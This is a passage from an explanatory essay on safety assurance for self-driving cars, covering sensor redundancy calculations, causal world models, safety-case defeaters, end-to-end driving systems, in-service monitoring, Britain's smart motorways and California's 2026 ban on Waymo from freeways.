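Redundant design can greatly reduce the amount of test data. In an example from BMW's framework, a car brakes when at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters the sensors miss zero, one and two pedestrians respectively. Werling and colleagues allow for the small sample by estimating the miss rates as 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the sensors fail independently, the probability that at least two miss the same pedestrian is

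p = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵.

Testing the complete system as a black box would take about 100,000 successful stops to support the same estimate, so the design cuts the data needed by a factor of 100. This is a simplified calculation to explain the method, not a result BMW measured on a production car, and it relies heavily on failures being independent. If one encounter in 10,000 involved spray that blinded two sensors at once, the system would fail about ten times as often as calculated, and 1,000 encounters would probably include no such case. Werling and colleagues assume independence only as a first step, and their framework has a separate analysis for failures that occur together.

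AMLAS and sensor voting are both component-level work, which Burton considers insufficient by itself. His system view still depends on it, because a claim that the car gives way to pedestrians is unsupported without a credible figure for how often it detects them. Component engineers also need the system view to decide what recall is enough, since that depends on the car's speed, the road and whether a human is supervising.

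Burton's group also recommends causal models of the car and its environment. Many AI systems contain a "world model", an internal representation used to predict what will happen next. Zou (2026), in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, argues that prediction is not enough for a safety case. A model may have learned that poor visibility is correlated with collisions, but engineers need to know how worsening visibility affects safety.

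The risk observed in collision records can differ from the risk that a condition causes. Suppose that fog in some region forms mainly before dawn, when the roads are almost empty. Few recorded collisions would involve fog, so a model trained on those records would rate it as fairly harmless and badly underestimate the risk of fog at rush hour. In the notation of causal inference, the records give P(collision | fog), while the engineers need P(collision | do(fog)), the risk if fog were imposed on the road regardless of the hour.

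*Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* (Zou, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2026) proposes models that combine explicit constraints, probabilities and causal links in a form that people can read and machines can check. Engineers could use them to trace a hazard to its causes and derive requirements. The car could also use such a model while driving to monitor whether the conditions for safe operation still hold.

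The remaining remedy is to write counter-arguments, which safety engineers call defeaters, into the safety case. A defeater for the claim about operators might be that they paid attention in the trial only because they knew the company was watching. The company could answer it with recordings from ordinary shifts, or leave it in the case as an open doubt for the regulator to see. Some researchers use defeaters to score confidence in a claim. In one scheme that Herd and Burton describe, a claim with three of its five defeaters eliminated gets a confidence of 3/5. They warn that this does not mean 60 per cent. The score is also weak because a team that thinks of few defeaters can easily eliminate them all.

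### When the model leaves something out

A causal model contains only what its builders thought to include. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) argues more generally that better calibration cannot add a hazard that lies outside the possibilities a world model represents. Adjusting the probabilities for deer and elk, for example, would not have led Volvo's engineers to consider kangaroos.

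In the 2025 paper, Burton and his co-authors concede that some assurance uncertainty will inevitably remain because the environment and the system are complex. They therefore ask for a "reflective and iterative" approach, in which the safety case clearly shows how strong or weak each claim is, and engineers revise the case as they learn more.

This reply doesn't remove the objection, but it makes the claims in the safety case more modest. Omissions are also easier to find in an explicit model than in a network. An Australian reviewer who read a list of the animals in the model would have asked about kangaroos straight away, but could not have found the omission by inspecting the network's weights.

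### Cars that learn the whole task

Most of these methods assume a car with separate parts, each with a job that engineers can describe. In end-to-end driving, a single learned system turns sensor data into steering and braking. It may have no separate pedestrian detector for which engineers could require 98 per cent recall. In 2023 Burton and McDermid left such systems out of their proposals, saying that these systems raised open issues that needed much more research and public debate. The 2025 paper does consider them, and predicts that they will severely strain the methods.

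The developers of these systems have not filled the gap. According to *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a review of the field, the public evidence that the systems are safe consists mostly of benchmark scores, and formal verification is far less developed. The review predicts that practical systems will need additional mechanisms that monitor or constrain the learned planner while the car is driving. Engineers could write conventional requirements for such a monitor, but it would need reliable information about the road to intervene at the right time.

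Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, attempted a safety case for SimLingo, a system of this type. SimLingo drives using a camera and accepts instructions in ordinary language, such as a request to overtake. The main claim is that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use, with the CARLA driving simulator as the stated context. The team analysed hazards in nine driving situations, including lane changes and reversing, and wrote reusable argument templates for rejecting dangerous instructions and carrying out safe ones.

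The published safety case is partial, and it develops the argument about instructions furthest. One of its goals is that SimLingo correctly processes its camera input, but Burton's work would lead a reviewer to doubt this part most. Yu and colleagues leave inconsistent perception and the handling of uncertainty to future work.

Other researchers have since found a defeater for the main claim. *Safe2Drive* (2026) tested SimLingo and another end-to-end model on 100 simulated routes: 75 with roadworks, 10 with jaywalking pedestrians and 15 with pedestrians or other vulnerable road users hidden from view. The tests revealed clear safety problems, including situations where the models acted unsafely even though they could observe the hazard.

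## Deciding on release and checking safety in service

Regulators have traditionally decided whether a car is safe before it goes on sale. Under type approval, an authority examines one design, and the manufacturer may then sell every car it builds to that design. Burton and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect an automated car to be adequately safe at release and remain so for life without further controls and updates. Roads change, other drivers adapt to the cars, and the manufacturer replaces the software. The safety case is therefore partly a prediction, which someone has to check against what happens in service.

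A manufacturer that promises to monitor its cars still needs evidence to justify putting the first ones on the road. Burton and McDermid set out what a regulator should consider.

### Whether to allow a release

They begin with *systematic task complexity*, their term for how hard it is to model completely everything that matters to a function and its setting. A regulator would ask how confidently anyone can specify safe behaviour, how unpredictable the technology is, and whether engineers can explain what the system did after an incident. It would also ask whether suitable test methods exist and whether the company can monitor the system in use. A function that reads speed-limit signs and warns the driver does fairly well on these questions, while pedestrian recognition for automated city driving does much worse.

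Burton and McDermid leave the exact criteria to future research but expect them to be relative. For example, a regulator might take automated lane keeping in good weather on well-mapped roads as a reference and apply the measures that worked there to functions of similar complexity, such as an overtaking assistant. This is sensible for a modest step but helps little with the first robotaxi, which has no well-understood predecessor.

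The regulator must also decide how much residual risk to tolerate. The French principle GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*) requires a new system to be at least as good overall as the one it replaces. Burton and McDermid also mention a numerical target from the European Union of 10⁻⁷ hazardous events per hour, or one every ten million hours. If each car drives for an hour a day, a fleet of 100,000 cars would meet this target with three or four hazardous events a year, and a fleet of ten million with one every day. The public might accept the first rate but not the second, and Burton and McDermid expect targets to need adjusting as use grows.

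A small fleet poses a different problem, because it can be more dangerous than the target allows and still record no hazardous events. If 1,000 cars were ten times as dangerous as the target allows, they would still have a 69 per cent chance of a year without one (e^−0.365). Burton and McDermid therefore want several indicators, each with a stated tolerance and level of confidence, and separate criteria for different driving scenarios. They also warn that simple comparisons with existing accident rates may not be ethically tolerable, because such comparisons set systematic machine errors against human ones.

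The regulator then has three options. It can apply existing standards, if necessary restricting what the system does or where it operates so that the standards cover it. It can accept an equivalent argument, in which the manufacturer and operator show that other measures achieve the safety the standards aim for. Or it can prohibit the system, which Burton and McDermid admit "might seem draconian".

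In January 2023, Burton and McDermid knew of no standard, published or in preparation, that dealt adequately with emergent complexity and resilience. For a self-driving car in a city, there were few options besides prohibition and an equivalent argument. An equivalent argument leaves some assurance uncertainty, which the regulator has to offset with tighter conditions of use and closer monitoring. How much tighter the conditions should be is a matter of judgement, since Burton and McDermid offer no formula for converting doubt about an argument into, say, a lower speed limit.

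### What to monitor and what to change

Burton and McDermid want a monitoring loop at each of the framework's three layers after release. Such monitoring might detect, for example, that electric scooters have become popular in a district where robotaxis operate.

When monitoring software in the car detects images unlike those the recognition network was trained on, the car slows down and leaves more room. But if engineers could specify every condition in which the car should drive more cautiously, they could have designed the main system to handle those conditions. The monitor only helps with unforeseen situations if it uses a different model of the road and can detect what the main system misses. Where a person also supervises the car, engineers must limit how far the software adapts by itself, or the person and the software may work against each other.

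Analysts at the company check the assumptions in the safety case and find that alerts are rising every week, although the case assumed few scooters. They can order more tests, have the software changed and reassessed, or withdraw the cars from the district in the meantime. Burton and McDermid call this *continuous assurance*. It is meant to find flaws in the safety argument, while the monitor in the car keeps the current journey safe. It works only if the safety case states the limits within which each claim holds and the events that trigger a review.

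The regulator compares the risk companies predicted with the accidents and near misses that occur. In 2022 the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a British government body, proposed giving this job to an "in-use regulator" and keeping it separate from approval before release. If one make of car has too many scooter accidents, the regulator works with that manufacturer. If every make has the problem equally, the specification is probably at fault, and the regulator changes the rules.

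Each loop also needs a way to distinguish real deterioration from a passing fluctuation, since a festival may cause a week of scooter alerts. Burton and McDermid knew of no public data on such monitoring in the car industry. They pointed to healthcare, where researchers used Bayesian networks on patient data to find where the causes of harm differed from those in the hazard analysis.

### Why early warnings are hard to find

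A regulator who relies on accident counts learns of a danger only after people have been hurt. A leading indicator is a measurement that signals rising risk before anyone is hurt. Burton and McDermid suggest that companies report how many technical updates they make, how often they have to change the safety case and how often human operators intervene.

All these figures are ambiguous. The number of interventions may fall because the car is driving better or because the operators have stopped paying attention. At Tempe, Uber's incentive schemes rewarded operators for not intervening, so a low count could have concealed the danger. Frequent updates may mean a company's software has many faults or the company is quick to fix them.

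Choosing an indicator is also difficult because engineers need some idea of how an accident would happen. Burton and McDermid accept that engineers will often identify the right indicator only by studying the system's behaviour afterwards, for use in later versions. Near a tipping point, the warning may also come too late to act on. The CDEI scheme deals with part of the problem by letting the regulator revise its list of notifiable events as it learns.

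Assumptions already named in the safety case are easier to monitor than risk itself, but someone still has to monitor them.

### The smart motorway roll-out

The signs on Britain's smart motorways can also open the hard shoulder, the emergency lane at the edge of the road, to ordinary traffic. According to McDermid and colleagues, the original safety case relied on a trial with emergency refuges every 500 metres and a reduced speed limit on the hard shoulder. On the trial stretch of the M42, journey reliability improved by 22 per cent and injury accidents fell by half.

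The roll-out allowed refuges 1.6 km apart and the usual limit of 70 mph, and the network lacked consistent equipment for detecting stopped vehicles. A driver whose engine failed just past a refuge might now have to coast for 1.6 km instead of 500 metres to reach the next one. If the car stopped short, the traffic behind would approach it faster. The wider spacing and higher speed limit both weakened the protection against a vehicle stopped in a live lane, so the results on the M42 were no longer good evidence for the roads that followed.

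McDermid and colleagues report a "significant increase in accidents" on those stretches afterwards, and their analysis includes fatal accidents involving stopped traffic. They give no figure for the increase, and they say that, with limited information, they could only hypothesise about some of the causes. They also don't separate the effects of wider spacing, higher speed and missing detectors. Establishing the size of the increase would require comparing official casualty figures for these stretches with those for similar motorways carrying similar traffic. But the design alone shows that the roads did not match the safety case.

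Continuous assurance would have helped here even without a leading indicator. The safety case would have stated that it was valid only for the 500-metre spacing and the lower speed, so a plan for 1.6 km spacing would have triggered a new analysis before construction began. McDermid and colleagues conclude that the authorities either did not do this analysis or did it ineffectively. They list cost pressure and the lack of an independent safety regulator for highways among the contributing factors.

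### Waymo's average and its freeway ban

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has by far the better evidence of safety on the road. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver. By Waymo's own analysis, they were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes (841 fewer) than human drivers would have been, and in 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an independent American research body, counted 1.28 Waymo crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*.

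On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) nevertheless barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways as "an imminent hazard to public safety". KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. Another had apparently tried to get past a traffic break, in which highway patrol officers hold back the vehicles behind them. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all its markets, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

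The low crash rate and the hazard are compatible. An overall crash rate R is an average of the rates on different kinds of road, weighted by how much the cars use each one:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …

Here w is a road type's share of the miles and r is the crash rate on it. A severe local danger can hardly affect the overall crash reduction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one mile in 10,000 passes a freeway closure, and that the cars have injury crashes there at 100 times the average human rate. If they have 82 per cent fewer injury crashes everywhere else, the overall reduction is still 81 per cent.

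The crash count also leaves out near misses, such as a car driving into a closure and narrowly missing the workers. In early 2026, Waymo was comparing its cars with human benchmarks for surface streets, which exclude freeways. If the June figures use the same benchmarks, they are weak evidence about freeway driving. Results also differ between cities. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) gives the IIHS reductions as 76 per cent in Phoenix, 71 per cent in Los Angeles and 35 per cent in San Francisco.

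The freeway failures occurred where the car had to respond to the work of other organisations. A road crew or a police officer changes the rules of a road for a few hours, and the car has to recognise the change from cones, signs or the movement of a patrol car. The red X on a British motorway poses a similar problem. These events fit Burton's argument that an analysis of the vehicle alone will miss such hazards well, but they don't meet his strict definition of emergence, because anyone could have foreseen that freeways would have roadworks.

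Waymo's cars had already driven into construction zones on 18 May, and KQED links to a June report that the company was recalling nearly 4,000 robotaxis to prevent this. The November incidents came after those corrective actions. A monitoring loop therefore has to gather evidence that the remedy works as well as evidence of the fault. The DMV based its order on the incursions themselves. It restricted the ODD, and the service continued on city streets.

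### What the law can ask for

Burton and colleagues recommend outcome-based regulation, which stipulates "what to argue instead of how to argue safety", because traditional standards cannot keep pace with the technology. For example, an outcome-based rule about roadworks would require a manufacturer to show that its car stays out of closed lanes, but let the manufacturer choose the method and the evidence. A conventional rule might instead require the car to detect a standard cone at 100 metres. More detailed guidance would go into publicly available specifications, which committees can update faster than full standards.

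Under the CDEI proposal, a manufacturer would write a "Safe and Ethical Operating Concept" explaining how its car will obey the road rules, avoid causing collisions, reduce the risk of collisions that others cause, and enter and leave its ODD. It would then submit a safety case with evidence that the car does so.

California's treatment of Waymo is partly outcome-based, because the freeway restriction stays until the company demonstrates "effective corrective action" and the DMV's published statement prescribes no particular fix. But California made this demand only after failures on public roads, whereas Burton and colleagues want manufacturers to argue beforehand that their controls are effective. According to Burton and McDermid, approval under the European Union's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles depends both on a fixed set of scenarios and tests and on an assessment of the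 manufacturer's safety concept and the credibility of its simulations. The manufacturer must also report on its cars in service.

Fixed tests are the same for every applicant, and a regulator can run them without understanding how the car works. But a developer can prepare for the listed scenarios and neglect the rest. Outcome-based rules avoid this, but the regulator needs enough expertise to judge arguments that may have little in common. Such rules would have achieved little in Arizona in 2018, because the state did not examine companies' safety plans.

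### Who bears the risk and who checks the argument

Learning in service exposes people to risk who never agreed to take part. Scientific American's *We Need Smarter Driverless Vehicle Regulations* calls for strong federal and state rules, arguing that automated driving endangers everyone who shares the road as well as the passengers. For example, robotaxi rides put the workers on Route 101 at risk without benefiting them.

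In reply, Burton proposes introducing the cars only as fast as confidence in the safety argument allows. Burton and McDermid add regulatory sandboxes, in which a company runs a pilot project while the regulator develops and evaluates the rules. These restrictions reduce the possible harm, since 100 cars expose a city to about a hundredth of the risk from 10,000 identical ones. They do not mean that anyone has consented to the risk, which is partly why Burton and colleagues want the public to help set the safety targets. If Waymo's figures are right, delay also leaves people at a higher risk of injury, because human drivers on city streets are more dangerous per mile than its cars.

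Another objection is that manufacturers write their own safety cases. They choose the claims, the evidence and the doubts to disclose, and they can sell the car only if the regulator is satisfied. Burton and McDermid's proposals include third-party assessment before release and, under the CDEI scheme, an in-use regulator who analyses the operating data. The IIHS study is a useful outside check on Waymo's crash record, but Waymo describes that record as "retrospective validation" and says it judges readiness through its safety case.

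Reviewing a safety case requires much more access to information than counting crashes. The assessor needs the test data, the incident logs and the history of software changes, and must know enough about road operations to question what the manufacturer left out. An assessor who sees only the finished document can check the evidence for each claim, but may not notice that a claim is missing, such as one about roadworks.
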